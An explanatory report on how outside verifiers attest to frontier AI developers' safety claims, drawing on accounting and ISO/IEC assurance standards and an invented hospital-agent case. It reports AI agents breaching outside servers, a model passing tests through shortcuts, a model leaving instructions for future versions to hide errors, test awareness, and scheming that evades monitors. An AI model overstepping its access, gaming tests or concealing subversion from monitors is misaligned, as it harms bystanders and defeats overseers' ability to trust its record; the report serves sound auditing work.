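# Third-party verification and attestation of AI developers' safety claims

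## What an attestation is and who takes part in one

Companies that build advanced AI systems make public claims about how safe those systems are. In third-party verification, someone outside the company checks such a claim. An attestation is the checker's formal statement of the result. Financial auditors and product-testing laboratories have done comparable work for decades, but the practice is new in AI, and its practitioners do not yet use its main terms consistently.

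Most attention goes to frontier developers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines these as companies that train general-purpose models from scratch, or significantly extend the capabilities of existing ones, and whose systems are at most a year behind the state of the art. Such a developer typically publishes a safety framework, a document that commits it to certain precautions. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, describes the usual steps. The developer first tests whether a model has crossed a threshold of dangerous capability, such as the ability to give substantial help with biological weapons. If it has, the developer adds safeguards and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. With a new model or system, the developer often also publishes a system card, which describes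 its properties and risks.

An outside evaluator is an organisation that tests a model or reviews the developer's testing of it. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four of them, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI linked the agreements to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which it had agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. Outside evaluators are useful because, according to *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, people outside a company may find it difficult to know whether the company follows its own framework.

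### An invented case

Suppose a developer, D, sells an AI agent, M. An agent is a system that carries out multi-step tasks by operating software on a user's behalf. D claims that M, as deployed, does not act outside the scope its users authorise. D engages a verifier, V, to examine the claim, and V issues a statement. A hospital that wants M to handle referrals and appointments reads the statement and buys the product. A state regulator with questions about D's safety practices also reads it and gives it some weight. A stranger in another state runs a small web server. She does not use M, has no contract with any of these parties, and has never heard of V. If M broke into her server and deleted files while searching for a missing referral letter, she would bear the damage.

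Real organizations have been in the stranger's position. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Similar cases came to light afterwards, and ITPro mentions an Australian government website among the targets. Outside testing can also expose third parties to this risk. OpenAI has reported that a configuration error let models reach the public internet during exercises that Irregular, one of its external cybersecurity testing partners, meant to keep offline.

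D's sentence about M is the claim. To check it, V needs criteria, the benchmarks used to measure the thing in question. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *Assurance Engagements other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information* (2022) gives this definition as part of ISAE 3000, the international standard that accountants use when they give assurance on matters other than past financial figures. Criteria for D's claim would have to settle what counts as authorised. If a clerk asks M to find the referral letter and M opens a colleague's mailbox that nobody mentioned, it is defensible to call that either authorised or unauthorised, and D's claim may be true under one reading and false under the other. Few ready-made criteria exist. WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports OpenAI's position that there are currently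 no standards for embedded evaluations, in which outsiders work inside the company.

Evidence is the information V uses to reach its conclusion, such as logs of M's actions, V's own tests, and interviews with D's engineers. Accountants judge the quantity of evidence (its sufficiency) separately from its quality (its appropriateness), and the distinction is useful here too. A hundred thousand logs from D's test environment would be sufficient in quantity, but they might not be appropriate evidence for a claim about M "as deployed".

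ICAEW, a professional body for chartered accountants, describes assurance work as a relationship between three parties: the responsible party, which answers for the subject matter, the practitioner, who checks it, and the users. In the invented case, D is the responsible party and V is the practitioner, or verifier. The hospital and the regulator are the users. Under ISAE 3000, the intended users are those whom the practitioner "expects will use the assurance report". "Relying party" is a better name for them here, because they act on V's statement and may never handle M themselves. This scheme doesn't include the stranger, who is an affected party, someone whom a false claim could harm whether or not she uses the system. Brundage and colleagues observe that the outsiders who bear the risks of frontier AI "have little ability to scrutinize or contest" the outcomes.

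One party can hold two of these roles. The hospital relies on V's statement and would also suffer if M corrupted its records. Its patients would suffer too, though hardly any of them will have read the statement.

### Asserting, attesting, accepting

The story involves three separate acts. D asserts that M stays within its authorised scope, V attests to what it found when it checked, and the hospital accepts the claim, meaning that it treats the claim as good enough to act on. V cannot make this last decision for the hospital, because it depends on the hospital's own needs and tolerance for risk. The hospital can accept the claim carelessly even if V attested carefully, for instance if V examined M with access only to a calendar and the hospital gives M access to prescriptions.

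OpenAI distinguishes outside testing from the decision to deploy. Its *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes such evaluations as supplying "additional evidence for claims" about capabilities and safeguards. Elsewhere, OpenAI says outside evaluators' input helps inform its deployment decisions. The developer still makes those decisions, so the company that made the claim is often the first to act on an evaluator's work.

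Much of what evaluators produce is advice to the developer. METR (2025), a research organisation that tests frontier models, reviewed the experiments OpenAI had run before releasing gpt-oss-120b and made 17 recommendations to OpenAI's researchers and its Safety Advisory Group. Goodfire's "primary audience" in the 2026 agreements is likewise OpenAI's researchers, although it will also publish findings. Such advice can greatly improve a system. An attestation instead gives someone who has not seen the evidence a reason to believe or doubt the developer's claim.

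### The definition in ISO/IEC 17000

The most widely applicable definition comes from the standards bodies ISO and IEC, whose vocabulary for testing, inspection and certification covers objects such as products, services, organisations and claims. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) defines attestation as the "issue of a statement", based on a decision, "that fulfilment of specified requirements has been demonstrated". A specified requirement is a stated need or expectation, so it serves the same purpose as criteria in accounting.

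The same vocabulary places attestation at the end of a sequence. Applied to M, the sequence would run as follows:

1. V selects what to examine, for example a sample of M's sessions at several customers.
2. V determines the facts, by testing M, inspecting it or auditing D.
3. Someone reviews whether that work was suitable and adequate for the question.
4. On the strength of the review, V decides whether D has demonstrated what it claimed.
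5. V issues the statement.

Testing alone is therefore not an attestation. If V tested M for six months but published no conclusion, the hospital would have no attestation to rely on, however good the tests were.

Read strictly, the ISO/IEC definition covers only favourable statements, because an attestation must state that the requirements *are* met. A report with an adverse conclusion would not count. This is too narrow for AI, where an adverse or partial conclusion may be the most useful thing a hospital could read. An attestation is better defined as a verifier's formal statement that it has checked a claim against stated criteria, together with its conclusion, whatever that is. A note to the ISO/IEC definition cautions that the assurance is not by itself a contractual or legal guarantee, and that its legal effect depends on other rules. The same is true under the broader definition.

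ISO/IEC also sort assessments by who carries them out. In a first-party assessment, the assessor is the organisation that provides the object, here D. In a second-party assessment, it is someone with a user interest in the object, such as the hospital. In a third-party assessment, it is someone who is independent of the provider and has no user interest. If D hired a consultant and directed the work, the assessment would still be first-party because D controlled it. ISO/IEC include regulators that implement product legislation in their examples of organisations representing user interests, so if the state regulator tested M itself, they would class that as a second-party assessment.

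Under this scheme, D can also attest, and a first-party attestation is called a declaration. Much of a system card is close to a declaration. Calling both D's declaration and V's report "attestations" would make it harder to tell who makes a claim from who checks it, so it is clearer to keep the word for the verifier's statement.

In the ISO/IEC sense, a "third party" is the checker, but lawyers and insurers often use the term for a bystander who gets hurt. Brundage and colleagues use it both ways, writing of third-party verification and also of errors that harm "third parties". The stranger with the web server is a third party only in the bystander sense.

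The word "attestation" has several meanings. Under Apollo Research's terms with OpenAI, as quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo may publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI provides a "formal attestation" or Apollo can establish the point independently. Here the developer does the attesting, so "company statement" is a safer name for what it supplies. In engineering, hardware attestation means that a chip produces signed evidence about its own identity and configuration. Accountants distinguish an "attestation engagement", in which the practitioner checks someone else's measurement of the subject against the criteria, from a "direct engagement", in which the practitioner does the measuring. V could do either, by reviewing D's tests of M or by designing and running its own.

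### Evaluation, audit, certification and approval

Brundage and colleagues define evaluation as any activity that measures, characterises or analyses the properties of AI systems or of the organisations that run them. If V gives M a thousand staged tasks and counts how often it oversteps, that is an evaluation, and its product is a number. Verification is the further step of confirming whether a specific claim is true. V takes it when it asks whether the count bears out what D said. (Brundage and colleagues use "assessment" as the general word for either activity or both.)

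In practice, outside assessors' work fits this only loosely. The Frontier Model Forum's report lists three functions for them. They may confirm the developer's work by repeating its tests or examining its reasoning, test the robustness of its conclusions with methods of their own choosing, or supplement its staff with expertise or labor. The report describes the last function as less about evaluating safety claims. Accountants would probably treat it as consulting, which ISAE 3000 excludes from assurance work. An outside evaluator's name in a system card therefore does not establish that anyone verified the developer's claims.

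ISO/IEC use "verification" more narrowly and pair it with "validation". Verification confirms that a claim about past events or existing results is truthful, and validation confirms that a claim about an intended future use is plausible. Apollo is to assess four claims at OpenAI. One is about the past: that models have not attempted subversion (covert work against their developers' intentions) during internal use. Another is that the reasoning behind subversion would be detectable, which concerns what would happen if a model tried. D's claim to the hospital that M "does not act outside the scope" is of both kinds, because it covers M's record and its future behavior.

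Brundage and colleagues define an audit as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, to provide assurance that stated information is accurate or that the organisation meets the applicable standards. In an audit of D, V would examine M's behaviour, but it would also want to know who at D can change M's permissions, what happened after earlier incidents, and whether the version it tested is the version the hospital will get. The attestation is the statement that results from this examination. The same audit team could express more or less confidence in that statement, depending on the work it did.

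The glossary of Brundage and colleagues does not define certification or approval, but the ISO/IEC vocabulary defines certification as third-party attestation about any object except an assessment body, for which the word is accreditation. By that definition, V's favourable statement about M is already a certification. In ordinary speech, the word suggests something more durable: a certificate issued under a standing set of rules by a body that keeps checking the product and can suspend or withdraw the certificate if the product stops meeting the requirements. Brundage and colleagues want AI certifications to work in roughly this way, staying valid only while their underlying assumptions hold. A single report by V on one version of M would not provide this continued checking, and the hospital would be unwise to treat it as if it did.

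Electropedia's entry *approval* (2013), which takes its wording from the 2004 edition of ISO/IEC 17000, defines approval as permission to market or use a product or process for stated purposes or under stated conditions. Only someone with the relevant authority can grant it, such as a regulator with licensing powers or, for use inside the hospital, the hospital's management. V's statement may persuade them to approve M, but it does not itself permit D to do anything. Approval can also rest solely on the completion of specified procedures, so an authority could approve M without checking whether D's claim was true.

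### Three silences

Suppose D states in its sales brochure that an independent verifier has examined M and nobody has raised a concern. The words "nobody has raised a concern" could describe quite different situations.

The verifier, V, may run its tests, read the logs and find no case in which M went beyond its instructions. Accountants report this kind of result in a limited assurance engagement, where the conclusion conveys whether anything has come to the practitioner's attention that suggests a material misstatement. The strength of this evidence depends on how hard V looked, what D let it see, and whether V reached a conclusion at all. Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, a list of the organisation's assessments, records low rates of covert deception and sabotage for one model, while for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the developer Anthropic, Apollo "declined to provide any formal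 assessment". Neither entry contains bad news, but only the one with the low rates is evidence of good behaviour.

An authority may have had the power to intervene and not used it. The state regulator received V's statement and could have demanded more documents or tried to stop the sale, but it did nothing. Its staff may have read the statement closely and agreed with it, or they may have been busy with other files or doubted that their powers covered an AI agent in a hospital. Outsiders can't tell which from the regulator's inaction alone. In some fields, a rule allows an activity to go ahead if the authority doesn't object within a set period, whatever its reason for not objecting.

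In another case, an affected party did not object. The stranger has filed no complaint against M because she does not know that M exists. Nobody sent her V's statement or asked for her view, and if she had learned of the sale, she might have found no office or court obliged to hear her. D's brochure is accurate about her too, since she has raised no concern.

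## What makes a safety claim verifiable

D's brochure also states that "M is safe". V cannot check this claim, because D could explain away anything M did. If M deleted a patient's file, D could reply that the file was a duplicate, that the hospital was running an old version, that the hospital had set the wrong permissions, or that one deletion a year is still safe. Each time D specifies another part of the claim in writing, it rules out one of these excuses.

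D can start by defining the property, meaning what M does or doesn't do. "M does not act outside the scope its users authorise" is better than "safe", but it needs a rule for scope. Suppose D adds that M oversteps whenever it opens, changes or sends anything in a system that the customer's written permissions don't list. That rule settles whether the clerk's search in a colleague's mailbox was out of scope. How results are counted matters as much as how the property is defined. OpenAI cites METR's tests of GPT-5.4, which at first suggested that the model could handle tasks that take people about 13 hours. Reviewers then found that the model had passed some tests by exploiting shortcuts, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours once METR stopped counting those as successes.

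Next, D has to specify which system the claim is about, in more detail than the model's name. OpenAI uses "configuration" for the exact system and test conditions, including the tools the model can use, the safeguards around it, and the "harness", the software that connects the model to its tools and keeps track of its work. These details can change results substantially. When the UK's AI Security Institute let models process 100 million tokens (small units of text) instead of 10 million in simulated cyberattacks, performance improved by up to 59%. D therefore writes "M version 4.2, with access to the referral database and the calendar, and with the standard filters on".

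The claim also needs a threshold. Without one, "does not act outside" means never, so a single overstep would refute the claim and no amount of testing could confirm it. D settles on "fewer than 1 in 10,000 sessions". But if M broke into the stranger's web server, that would count as one session with an overstep, the same as opening the wrong calendar, and D's claim could still be true. A separate, much stricter threshold for irreversible damage would protect her better.

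D still has to state the conditions of use and the period. The conditions are who uses M, for what, and whether anyone is trying to make it misbehave. A test with cooperative clerks can't support a claim about attackers, and a test with clumsy attackers can't support one about skilled attackers. With all five parts in place, the claim reads:

> From 1 January to 30 June, hospital clerks used M version 4.2, with the tools and filters listed in the annex, for referrals and appointments. M acted outside customers' written permissions in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of these sessions.

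The verifier could find this claim false by examining the sessions and counting. But the developer could have worded the claim to leave out the uses in which the model does badly. For reasons like this, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to define their own metrics and criteria, instead of only validating an approach that the company picked.

### Past record and future use

The rewritten claim covers January to June, but the hospital wants to use M from July. Under ISO/IEC 17029, as ISO (2019) summarises it, V would verify a claim about the earlier period and validate a claim about the later one. V can verify M's record by examining what happened. To validate a claim about the period from July, V has to examine D's assumptions, for example that the hospital's work will resemble that of earlier customers and that D won't change the filters. However careful V is, it can only call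 the forecast plausible, because the events haven't happened yet.

Most AI safety claims combine past results with a forecast, as D's original claim did. Even a claim about an unreleased model combines them, since the developer has finished its tests but nobody outside has used the model. ISO/IEC guidelines from 2024 recognise mixed claims, which involve both verification and validation. Ideally, V would give a separate conclusion on each part. It might find D's figures for the first half of the year accurate and still think the forecast implausible for a hospital that plans to let M handle prescriptions.

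### Safety cases

A developer needs a way to connect its evidence to a broad claim about the future. Aviation and nuclear power have long used safety cases for this. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The developer breaks the main claim into smaller and smaller sub-claims until each is narrow enough for evidence to support it.

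D's case for M might have three sub-claims: M rarely tries to leave its permitted systems, access controls block most attempts, and a monitor stops the rest before they do damage. Test results would support the first, an inspection of the controls would support the second, and staged break-outs would support the third. D would also have to argue that the three together are enough to establish the main claim. All three could be true and the main claim still false if M's attempts are rare but tend to be the kind that gets past both the controls and the monitor.

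*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) equates "safe enough" with "does not pose unacceptable risk". Someone must still decide which risks are acceptable, and evidence about M isn't enough to decide that.

OpenAI has begun using safety cases, with reservations. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that when OpenAI published guidelines for one stage of training in September 2026, it called them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged the difficulty of making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. Those guidelines didn't cover deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before external release. OpenAI's argument for safety relies heavily on sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) during research, and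 more on models' alignment (their tendency to act as intended) as they gain broader access. A safety case that was adequate for a sandboxed model could therefore be inadequate once the same model is used in a hospital.

### Apollo's four claims at OpenAI

Apollo's assessment at OpenAI, which OpenAI describes as complementing its safety cases, shows how real claims compare with this standard. Different evidence would refute each of the four claims about subversion, which thezvi reproduces.

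"Training did not incentivize subversion" is a claim about the past, so tests of the finished model can't settle it. Training transcripts would refute it if they showed a model working covertly against its developers' intentions and earning a higher reward for doing so. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that a tendency to scheme may appear partway through training and then become hidden, so evaluators should also test checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training. But even if a checkpoint schemed in Apollo's tests, that wouldn't show that training rewarded scheming. To determine that, Apollo would have to examine the tasks, data and rewards OpenAI used in training.

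One confirmed instance of subversion in a test would disprove the claim that "strong evaluations and red teaming do not elicit subversion". (Red teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its faults.) A weak search would not disprove the claim, so Apollo needs to state how much and what kind of effort counts as "strong".

One recorded attempt would also refute "Models have not attempted subversion during internal use". UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI had earlier found that GPT-5.6 Sol, while in training, began leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors from users. If a model did this during employees' ordinary work, it would be good evidence against the claim. Because it happened in training, it is more relevant to whether training encouraged such behaviour.

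The last claim, "Reasoning behind subversion would be detectable", would be false if a model subverted its developers without revealing enough in its written reasoning or actions for the monitors to notice. If models rarely attempt subversion, Apollo will have few natural cases to examine. It could create test cases, for instance by instructing a model to subvert and checking whether OpenAI's monitors catch it, although a model following instructions may hide its reasoning less well than one acting on its own. The clean record of internal use also depends on this claim for its value as evidence, because monitors that can't detect subversion will report none whether or not it occurs.

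The four claims, as published, don't specify a model or a period. UA.News reports that the agreement limits Apollo's access to certain models and evaluation periods, so Apollo's conclusions can cover only those.

### True of a part, misleading about the whole

V can reach a correct conclusion about what it examined and still mislead the hospital. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, which means studying only a part or a simplified version of a system or company as if that were enough to judge the whole. They describe four ways it can arise.

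*Portfolio blindness* occurs when a verifier audits only a developer's most visible or best-behaved system. Suppose V examines the version of M that D sells to hospitals. D's engineers use another version, which has access to the company's servers, and D has adapted a third for an insurer. V's favourable finding is true of the hospital version, but a reader who applies it to all of D's systems may be badly wrong.

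*Configuration drift* can happen without any change to the underlying model. In March, D gives M a web browser so that it can look up clinic addresses. M can now reach the stranger's server, which it couldn't do when V tested it. Less obvious changes, such as loosening a filter or sending some customers' requests to a different model, have similar effects.

Components that are safe separately can also make an unsafe product. Suppose M may read referral letters and a separate messaging agent may send appointment details to outside clinics. V tests each separately and finds that it keeps to its permissions. When the hospital connects them, M passes along a whole letter as "appointment details" and the messaging agent sends it out. Conversely, a bad result for a component doesn't establish that the product is dangerous, since strong controls can keep the risk low even when the model alone has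 worrying tendencies.

The fourth error is a *mismatch of security boundaries*. D protects M's public interface with logins, usage limits and monitoring, but leaves the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, on a poorly guarded server. A thief who copied the weights could run M without D's filters. V's report on the interface would still be accurate but of little use against this danger.

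Brundage and colleagues conclude that auditors should take the whole company as their main unit of analysis, though they accept that this is hard. The hospital should apply this lesson more modestly, by comparing the configuration in V's statement with the one it is about to install, including whatever it plans to connect to M.

### What clean tests can establish

Suppose a verifier runs a model on 300 staged hospital tasks and the model never oversteps. If its true rate of overstepping is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance that *n* runs all come out clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 300 clean runs, the bound is about 1%.

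For 300 clean runs, the bound is 1%. M's actual rate may be far lower, but the tests don't rule out 1%, which would mean about 10,000 oversteps a day at a million daily sessions. To support D's threshold of 1 in 10,000, V would need about 30,000 clean runs, and even those would be compatible with up to 100 oversteps a day.

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent. If V wrote only 30 tasks and ran each ten times, and M does nearly the same thing on each repeat, V has closer to 30 observations than 300, and the bound is nearer 10%. The runs must also be representative, meaning drawn from the same mixture of situations that M will meet in use. AI evaluators rarely have grounds to assume this. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult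 to make sure results "tell us much outside of the specific settings" of the test.

Safety claims are also harder to verify when a model can recognise tests. In 2026 Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform when it had reason to think that high scores might block its deployment. The model still answered correctly. But OpenAI reports that when Apollo read the model's reasoning, it found moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected an alignment test in 52% of these samples, compared with 0% in the counterfactual samples. In May 2026 Apollo reported that Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate of test awareness it had observed.

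Test recognition undermines this arithmetic, though it doesn't prove that a model behaves differently when it thinks nobody is testing it. GPT-5.5's correct answers are some evidence against deliberate underperformance. Suppose M recognises half of V's tests and always behaves well when it does. Then only 150 of the 300 clean runs are evidence about its ordinary behaviour, and the bound rises to at least 2%. If M recognises every test, V can't learn how often M oversteps in real use by running more of them.

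V can partly avoid this by examining logs of real sessions, where there is no test to recognise. It then has to account for the oversteps that D's monitor misses. If the monitor catches only one overstep in ten, 30,000 sessions without an alarm support a bound of 0.1%, ten times weaker than if it caught every overstep. Mallen nonetheless told NPR that there is "pretty strong evidence" that current systems aren't gaming their tasks for very long-term goals.

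### Validity conditions and expiry

V's conclusion can also go out of date. Under ISO/IEC guidelines, a verification or validation statement is normally a one-off attestation, based on the information available at the time and with no period of validity. A later check counts as a new assessment, not as surveillance that supports the original one. This suits a statement about what M did between January and June, since its truth won't change with time, but it suits a forecast about M much less well, because D may change M next week.

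Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. They want every audit finding, like every certification, to state the conditions under which it is valid and to lapse automatically when one of them fails. They also propose matching how often checks occur to how quickly things change, with periodic reviews for slow-moving matters such as governance, a new review after a major release or serious incident, and automated monitoring for settings that change often.

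V could write that its forecast for M holds until 31 December, provided that D keeps version 4.2 and the listed filters, gives M no new tools, and learns of no overstep that caused irreversible damage. The end date limits how long the forecast can stand after a change that nobody thought to list. The other conditions depend on someone noticing and reporting a change, and D will usually be the first to know. If D adds the web browser before then, V's forecast lapses that day, but the hospital will keep relying on it until D or V tells it to stop.

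## How much confidence an attestation expresses

Two verifiers could both report that they found nothing wrong with D's figures for January to June, even if one spent two weeks interviewing engineers and spot-checking logs and the other spent several months comparing D's logs with the hospitals' own records. Accountants distinguish two levels of assurance, limited and reasonable, and word their conclusions differently at each so that readers can tell which kind of work they are relying on.

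The international rules are in *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), published by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes standards for accountants. Verifiers from other professions can also use it if they meet ethical and quality-control requirements at least as demanding as those for accountants. A separate standard for sustainability reports applies to periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026 (IAASB, 2025), but a claim about an AI agent would still fall under ISAE 3000.

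American accountants follow standards from their professional body, the AICPA. Section AT-C 105 covers the concepts common to all attestation work, AT-C 205 covers "examinations", which give reasonable assurance, and AT-C 210 covers "reviews", which give limited assurance. According to O'Reilly's *AT-C 105 Concepts Common to All Attestation Engagements*, section 105 also applies to agreed-upon procedures. In these, the practitioner performs checks agreed with the client and reports the findings without drawing a conclusion, so the report gives no assurance.

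### The work behind each level

Engagement risk is the risk that V gives a clean conclusion on a statement that is materially wrong, meaning wrong enough to matter to its users. V must reduce this risk to an acceptably low level for reasonable assurance, but may accept a higher risk for limited assurance.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that D's count of oversteps is badly wrong and that D's own checks missed the error. If V's work would catch nine such errors in ten, the chance that V wrongly passes the count is 1%. If it would catch only four in ten, the chance is 6%. Accountants rarely calculate like this. The IAASB treats these risks as a matter of professional judgement and says that the level of assurance can't ordinarily be put into numbers. "Reasonable assurance" therefore differs from the 95% bound that V can compute from clean test runs. V might calculate that bound correctly and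 still have little assurance, for example because it never confirmed that D had given it the right version of M.

In a limited assurance engagement, V identifies where D's count is most likely to be wrong and concentrates there. It may rely mainly on questions to D's staff and on analytical procedures, which check whether the figures make sense together. If one hospital reported no oversteps and similar hospitals reported dozens, V would ask why. Once V has reason to think the count may be materially wrong, it must keep investigating until it can settle the matter.

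Asking questions isn't enough even at this level. Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed revisions to examination and review engagements in the attestation standards* (2026) describes a draft of AT-C 210 that reaffirms this and requires a reviewer to find other procedures when the subject is neither financial nor numerical and analytical procedures won't work. V couldn't support a review of M's behaviour just by interviewing the engineers who built it.

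For reasonable assurance, V must also understand D's internal controls over the count, judge their design, and confirm by more than interviews that D has implemented them. If V intends to rely on the monitor that records oversteps, it must test the monitor, perhaps by staging oversteps and seeing how many the monitor records. This test would expose a monitor that catches only one overstep in ten, but V might never run it in a limited assurance engagement. The draft of AT-C 210 doesn't require a reviewer to obtain evidence that the information it uses is accurate and complete, so V could count the oversteps in D's logs without establishing that the logs include every session.

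Reasonable assurance is not certainty, because V examines samples and most of its evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive. Limited assurance varies widely, from a level that raises readers' confidence to a degree "clearly more than inconsequential" to one just short of reasonable assurance.

Criteria that are unsuitable for reasonable assurance are also unsuitable for limited assurance, the lower level, so V couldn't give either on a claim as vague as "M is safe".

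The IAASB advises practitioners to aim for more assurance when a wrong conclusion would have worse consequences for the intended users. For some claims, the consequences would be so serious that only reasonable assurance would be meaningful. But the stranger with the web server isn't an intended user. If M could do little harm inside the hospital and a great deal outside it, V could follow this advice and still do too little work to protect her.

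### Writing the two conclusions

Suppose V has checked D's rewritten claim about version 4.2. If it did enough work for reasonable assurance, its conclusion takes a positive form:

> In our opinion, D's statement about M's sessions from 1 January to 30 June is correct, in all material respects, under the criteria in the annex.

For limited assurance, V uses a negative form:

> Based on the work described in this report, we are not aware of anything that leads us to believe that D's statement about M's sessions from 1 January to 30 June is materially incorrect under the criteria in the annex.

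The American wording follows the same pattern. Safari Books Online's *AT-C 205 Examination Engagements* describes an opinion on whether, in all material respects, the subject matter meets the criteria or the responsible party's assertion is fairly stated. Deloitte's *AICPA Issues Revised Statement on Review Engagements* (2020) explains that in a review the practitioner reports whether it "is aware of any material modifications that should be made".

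The less V looks, the easier it is for V to make a negative-form statement truthfully. Someone who had read a single log could honestly say that nothing had come to their attention. To prevent this, ISAE 3000 requires a meaningful amount of work and an informative summary of it. A limited assurance report must also state that the assurance is "substantially lower" than a reasonable assurance engagement would have given. AICPA (2020) also requires review reports to summarize the work. But if D quotes only V's conclusion in its brochure, the hospital won't see the summary or the warning.

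V can also give conclusions at different levels of assurance in one report. It might give reasonable assurance on the number of oversteps in the logs and limited assurance on whether the logs are complete. D's overall rate depends on both, so the hospital should treat it as cautiously as a figure with limited assurance.

### When V can't give a clean conclusion

Both conclusions above are unmodified, which means V found no reason to depart from the standard form. ISAE 3000 provides for three modified conclusions. The choice among them depends on whether V found an error or lacked evidence, and on how far the problem extends.

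| | Material, but confined to part of the statement | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| V finds that D's statement is wrong | Qualified conclusion | Adverse conclusion |
| V can't obtain enough evidence | Qualified conclusion | Disclaimer of conclusion, or withdrawal |

If D left one clinic's sessions out of its count, V might write that the statement is correct "except for" the effects of the omission. If the true rate across all customers was 1 in 500, V would conclude that D's statement is wrong, which is called an adverse conclusion. In a disclaimer, V states that it expresses no conclusion.

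*AS 3105*, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) for audits of listed companies in the US, gives detailed rules on the wording. A qualified opinion should include "except" or "exception", because phrases such as "subject to" aren't clear or forceful enough. When evidence is missing, the exception must concern the possible effect on the accounts, not the restriction itself. By analogy, V should write "except for any oversteps that we might have found in the night-shift logs" rather than "except for the limits on our access", so that the hospital knows what could be wrong.

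A problem can also be material without being numerically large. The PCAOB tells auditors to weigh qualitative factors as well as dollar amounts. One break-in at an outside server would barely change M's overstep rate, but V could reasonably treat the omission of that break-in from D's statement as material.

### When the developer refuses access

Suppose D won't let V see any logs from night shifts. V has no evidence that the night-shift figures are wrong, but it can't confirm them either. Under ISAE 3000, V must qualify its conclusion, disclaim one, or withdraw where the law allows. The PCAOB's rule is firmer, in that an auditor should ordinarily disclaim an opinion when restrictions imposed by the client significantly limit the audit.

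Brundage and colleagues want auditors of AI developers to draw "adverse inferences" when a company refuses access without adequate justification. They cite AS 3105 and ISA 705, an IAASB standard on modified opinions in financial audits, as precedents. But AS 3105 doesn't support an adverse *opinion* after such a refusal, because an auditor who gives one states that the accounts are wrong, and a refusal doesn't establish that.

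A weaker adverse inference fits the standards better. If D fails to provide a company statement that V requested, or V finds the statement unreliable, ISAE 3000 requires V to reconsider D's integrity and how far it can trust D's other evidence. V could reasonably do the same when D withholds logs, and could mention the refusal in its report.

D may well prefer a disclaimer. If the night-shift logs would show a rate of 1 in 500, D can avoid an adverse conclusion by withholding them. But auditing standards don't bind the hospital, which can treat the refusal as a bad sign and buy another product.

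Outsiders can learn even less when a reviewer withdraws. In February 2026 the AICPA's Auditing Standards Board proposed letting reviewers qualify or disclaim a conclusion when they lack evidence. According to the Journal of Accountancy, a reviewer should still withdraw if undetected errors could be both material and pervasive, and should disclaim only when withdrawal isn't practicable. Withdrawing keeps the reviewer's name off a nearly empty report. But if V withdraws instead of issuing a disclaimer, a hospital might never learn that V had started work.

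### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for frontier developers. Auditors take much of what the company tells them on trust at the lower levels, but check more for themselves and examine more of the company as the levels rise. The table gives Brundage and colleagues' estimates of readiness as of January 2026 and of cost, which they call highly uncertain. An API is the interface other software uses to send requests to a model.

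| Level | Duration | Access | Can detect | Cannot detect | Cost | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | API access to several model versions, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents; company statements | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents; basic failures of safeguards | Capabilities that need sophisticated prompting or tools; gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; deliberate concealment | About $300,000–$600,000 | Achievable now, with early pilots done |
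| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to model internals; samples of logs and training data; safety cases; incident records; interviews across the company | Negligence; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined; cherry-picked test results; basic security failures | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | About $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
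| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models; authority to examine any system or decision; continuous monitoring | Most concealment and corner-cutting; major undisclosed training runs; changes that invalidate earlier findings | Very sophisticated deception that compromises the monitoring or involves collusion; compromised hardware supply chains | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain; possibly early 2027, with significant investment |
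| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs of all infrastructure; short-notice inspections; several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs and systems without safeguards | Entirely new evasion techniques; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain; possibly late 2027, with significant investment |

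An AAL measures how well the auditor knows the company, not how safe the company is. Brundage and colleagues point out that an auditor could, in principle, conclude with high assurance that a developer's safeguards are very poor. A buyer should prefer a company with a good finding at AAL-2 to one with a terrible finding at AAL-3.

AAL-1 is labeled "limited assurance", but accountants use that term differently. In accounting, the level of assurance depends on the work V did on a particular claim. An AAL also depends on how much of the company the auditor examined. V could obtain reasonable assurance about M's oversteps from January to June and still be far from AAL-3, because it could do that work without learning anything about D's unreleased models.

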